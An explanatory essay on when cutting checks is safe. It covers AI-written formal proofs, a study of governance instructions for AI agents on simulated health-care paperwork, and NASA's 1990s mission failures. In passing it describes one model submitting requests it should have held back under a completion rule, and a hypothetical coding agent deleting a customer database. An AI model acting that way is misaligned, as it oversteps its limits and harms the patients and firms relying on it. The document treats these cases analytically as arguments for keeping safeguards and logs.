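Formal verification, or mathematical proof, can replace some repeated testing. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, published in October 2026, describes a project by Anthropic and Theorem. Anthropic's model Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, sometimes after patching bugs it had found. For comparison, verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

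The two achievements are not directly comparable. The seL4 team proved that the program's code does everything its specification requires and nothing else. The new proofs cover narrower properties. One shows that single-threaded test programs built from a particular library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It doesn't show that the library computes the right answer, or that it is safe with larger inputs. The 20 person-years also included developing methods and tools that later projects could reuse, so dividing one figure by the other would not meaningfully measure progress.

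Even so, narrow proofs can replace a lot of routine checking. Once a proof exists, a computer can easily recheck it, though a change to the code may require a new proof. People still have to decide which properties matter, because a proof that the coding agent's software never crashes would not stop the agent from deleting the customer database.

### Shorter instructions for AI agents

Firms also try to govern agents with written rules, but longer rules are not always better. In *When Agent Governance Helps*, Johnson and Naimi (2026) gave a model a governance procedure of about 5,200 characters before simulated health-care paperwork tasks, such as asking an insurer to approve a treatment in advance. They compared the results with those of the same model given no procedure, or given shorter or more specific instructions.

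| Model and tasks | No procedure | Full procedure | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6, a mid-sized open model, on two kinds of task | 2 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 4 of 20, with one sentence telling it to confirm that its changes had been saved |
| Claude Opus 4.8 on treatment approvals | 6 of 25 | 10 of 25 | 17 of 25, with a description of what each finished case must contain |

The difference between two and four successes could easily be chance. The score of 17 out of 25 is more impressive, but Johnson and Naimi had refined the case descriptions on the same 25 tasks. Without the case-specific facts, the model completed 12. Results also varied between models. The full procedure made no difference to GPT-5.6 Sol on treatment approvals, and it made Gemini 3.1 Pro clearly worse at another kind of task. Johnson and Naimi suggest that long rules help only models with spare capacity, but they have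 not tested this directly.

A control can itself cause errors. One procedure required agents to bring each case to its correct final status, which seems to have led one model to submit requests it should have held back. Adding permission to overrule the recommendation to submit made no difference. Rewriting that paragraph of the procedure so that refusing or escalating a case also counted as finishing it took one task from complete failure to complete success.

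The paper's design proposals go far beyond these measurements. Johnson and Naimi drew on 321 sources to design a framework with 26 components, and the experiment with the full procedure used eight of them fully and four partly. It did not test human approval or rules that software enforces. The advice to use three to seven agents, not ten or more, comes from the literature. The experiments measured whether agents finished their tasks, not whether the rules prevented harm. On this evidence, a firm could reasonably shorten an agent's instructions, but not remove safeguards against rare disasters.

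### NASA's "faster, better, cheaper"

NASA's experience in the 1990s shows what can happen when an organisation cuts too far. Its administrator, Daniel Goldin, wanted many small missions with lean management instead of a few expensive ones. The historian Howard McCurdy, in *Faster, Better, Cheaper* (2001), counted 16 missions, of which six failed, including a satellite called Clark that NASA cancelled before launch. Nine of the first ten missions to fly succeeded, including Mars Pathfinder, but four of the next five failed.

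The inquiries mostly blamed missing checks and overstretched staff. Mars Climate Orbiter was lost in 1999 because ground software reported the force of the spacecraft's thrusters in imperial units, while the navigators' software used metric ones. The specification required metric units, but nobody had tested the software thoroughly enough to catch the error. The investigators also criticised the small navigation team and poor communication between groups. Mars Polar Lander probably switched off its engines too early, when its sensors registered the jolt of its legs unfolding as a landing. Engineers had tested the legs with wrongly wired sensors and did not repeat the whole test after they fixed the wiring.

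A review team led by Thomas Young concluded in 2000 that the project behind these two spacecraft had been underfunded by at least 30%. But it also considered "faster, better, cheaper" a sound approach if managers applied it properly. Ten successes in 16 attempts may be a good result when each mission is cheap, and an agency can reasonably accept more failures in exchange for more science. Losing a lander because nobody repeated a test is much harder to defend.

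### Telling waste from protection

NASA could not tell from its early successes which cuts were safe, because a missing test does no harm until there is a fault it would have caught. Other signs of whether a cut is safe are available before anything fails.

| Question | Suggests waste | Suggests protection |
|---|---|---|
| What did a realistic test show? | The control misses the planted faults, or another control catches them all | It catches faults that nothing else catches |
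| Who wants it gone? | The people doing the work, with a specific complaint | Managers who need to meet a budget or deadline |
| What takes over its job? | A named control that someone has tested | "People will be careful" |
| Would anyone notice a mistake? | Yes, soon and at little cost | Only after a serious loss |

Rae advises safety professionals to be suspicious of any money-saving cut that workers have not asked for. Workers can also be wrong, because a tedious check may be effective. Their complaints are a reason to test a control, but not enough reason to abolish it.

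The last question in the table is easy to overlook. NASA saved money by not having Mars Polar Lander send data during its descent, so investigators could only infer why it crashed. The coding firm would make the same mistake if it dropped its approval step and deleted the agent's logs in the same week. If it keeps the logs, it can at least find out what the agent did and restore the step.
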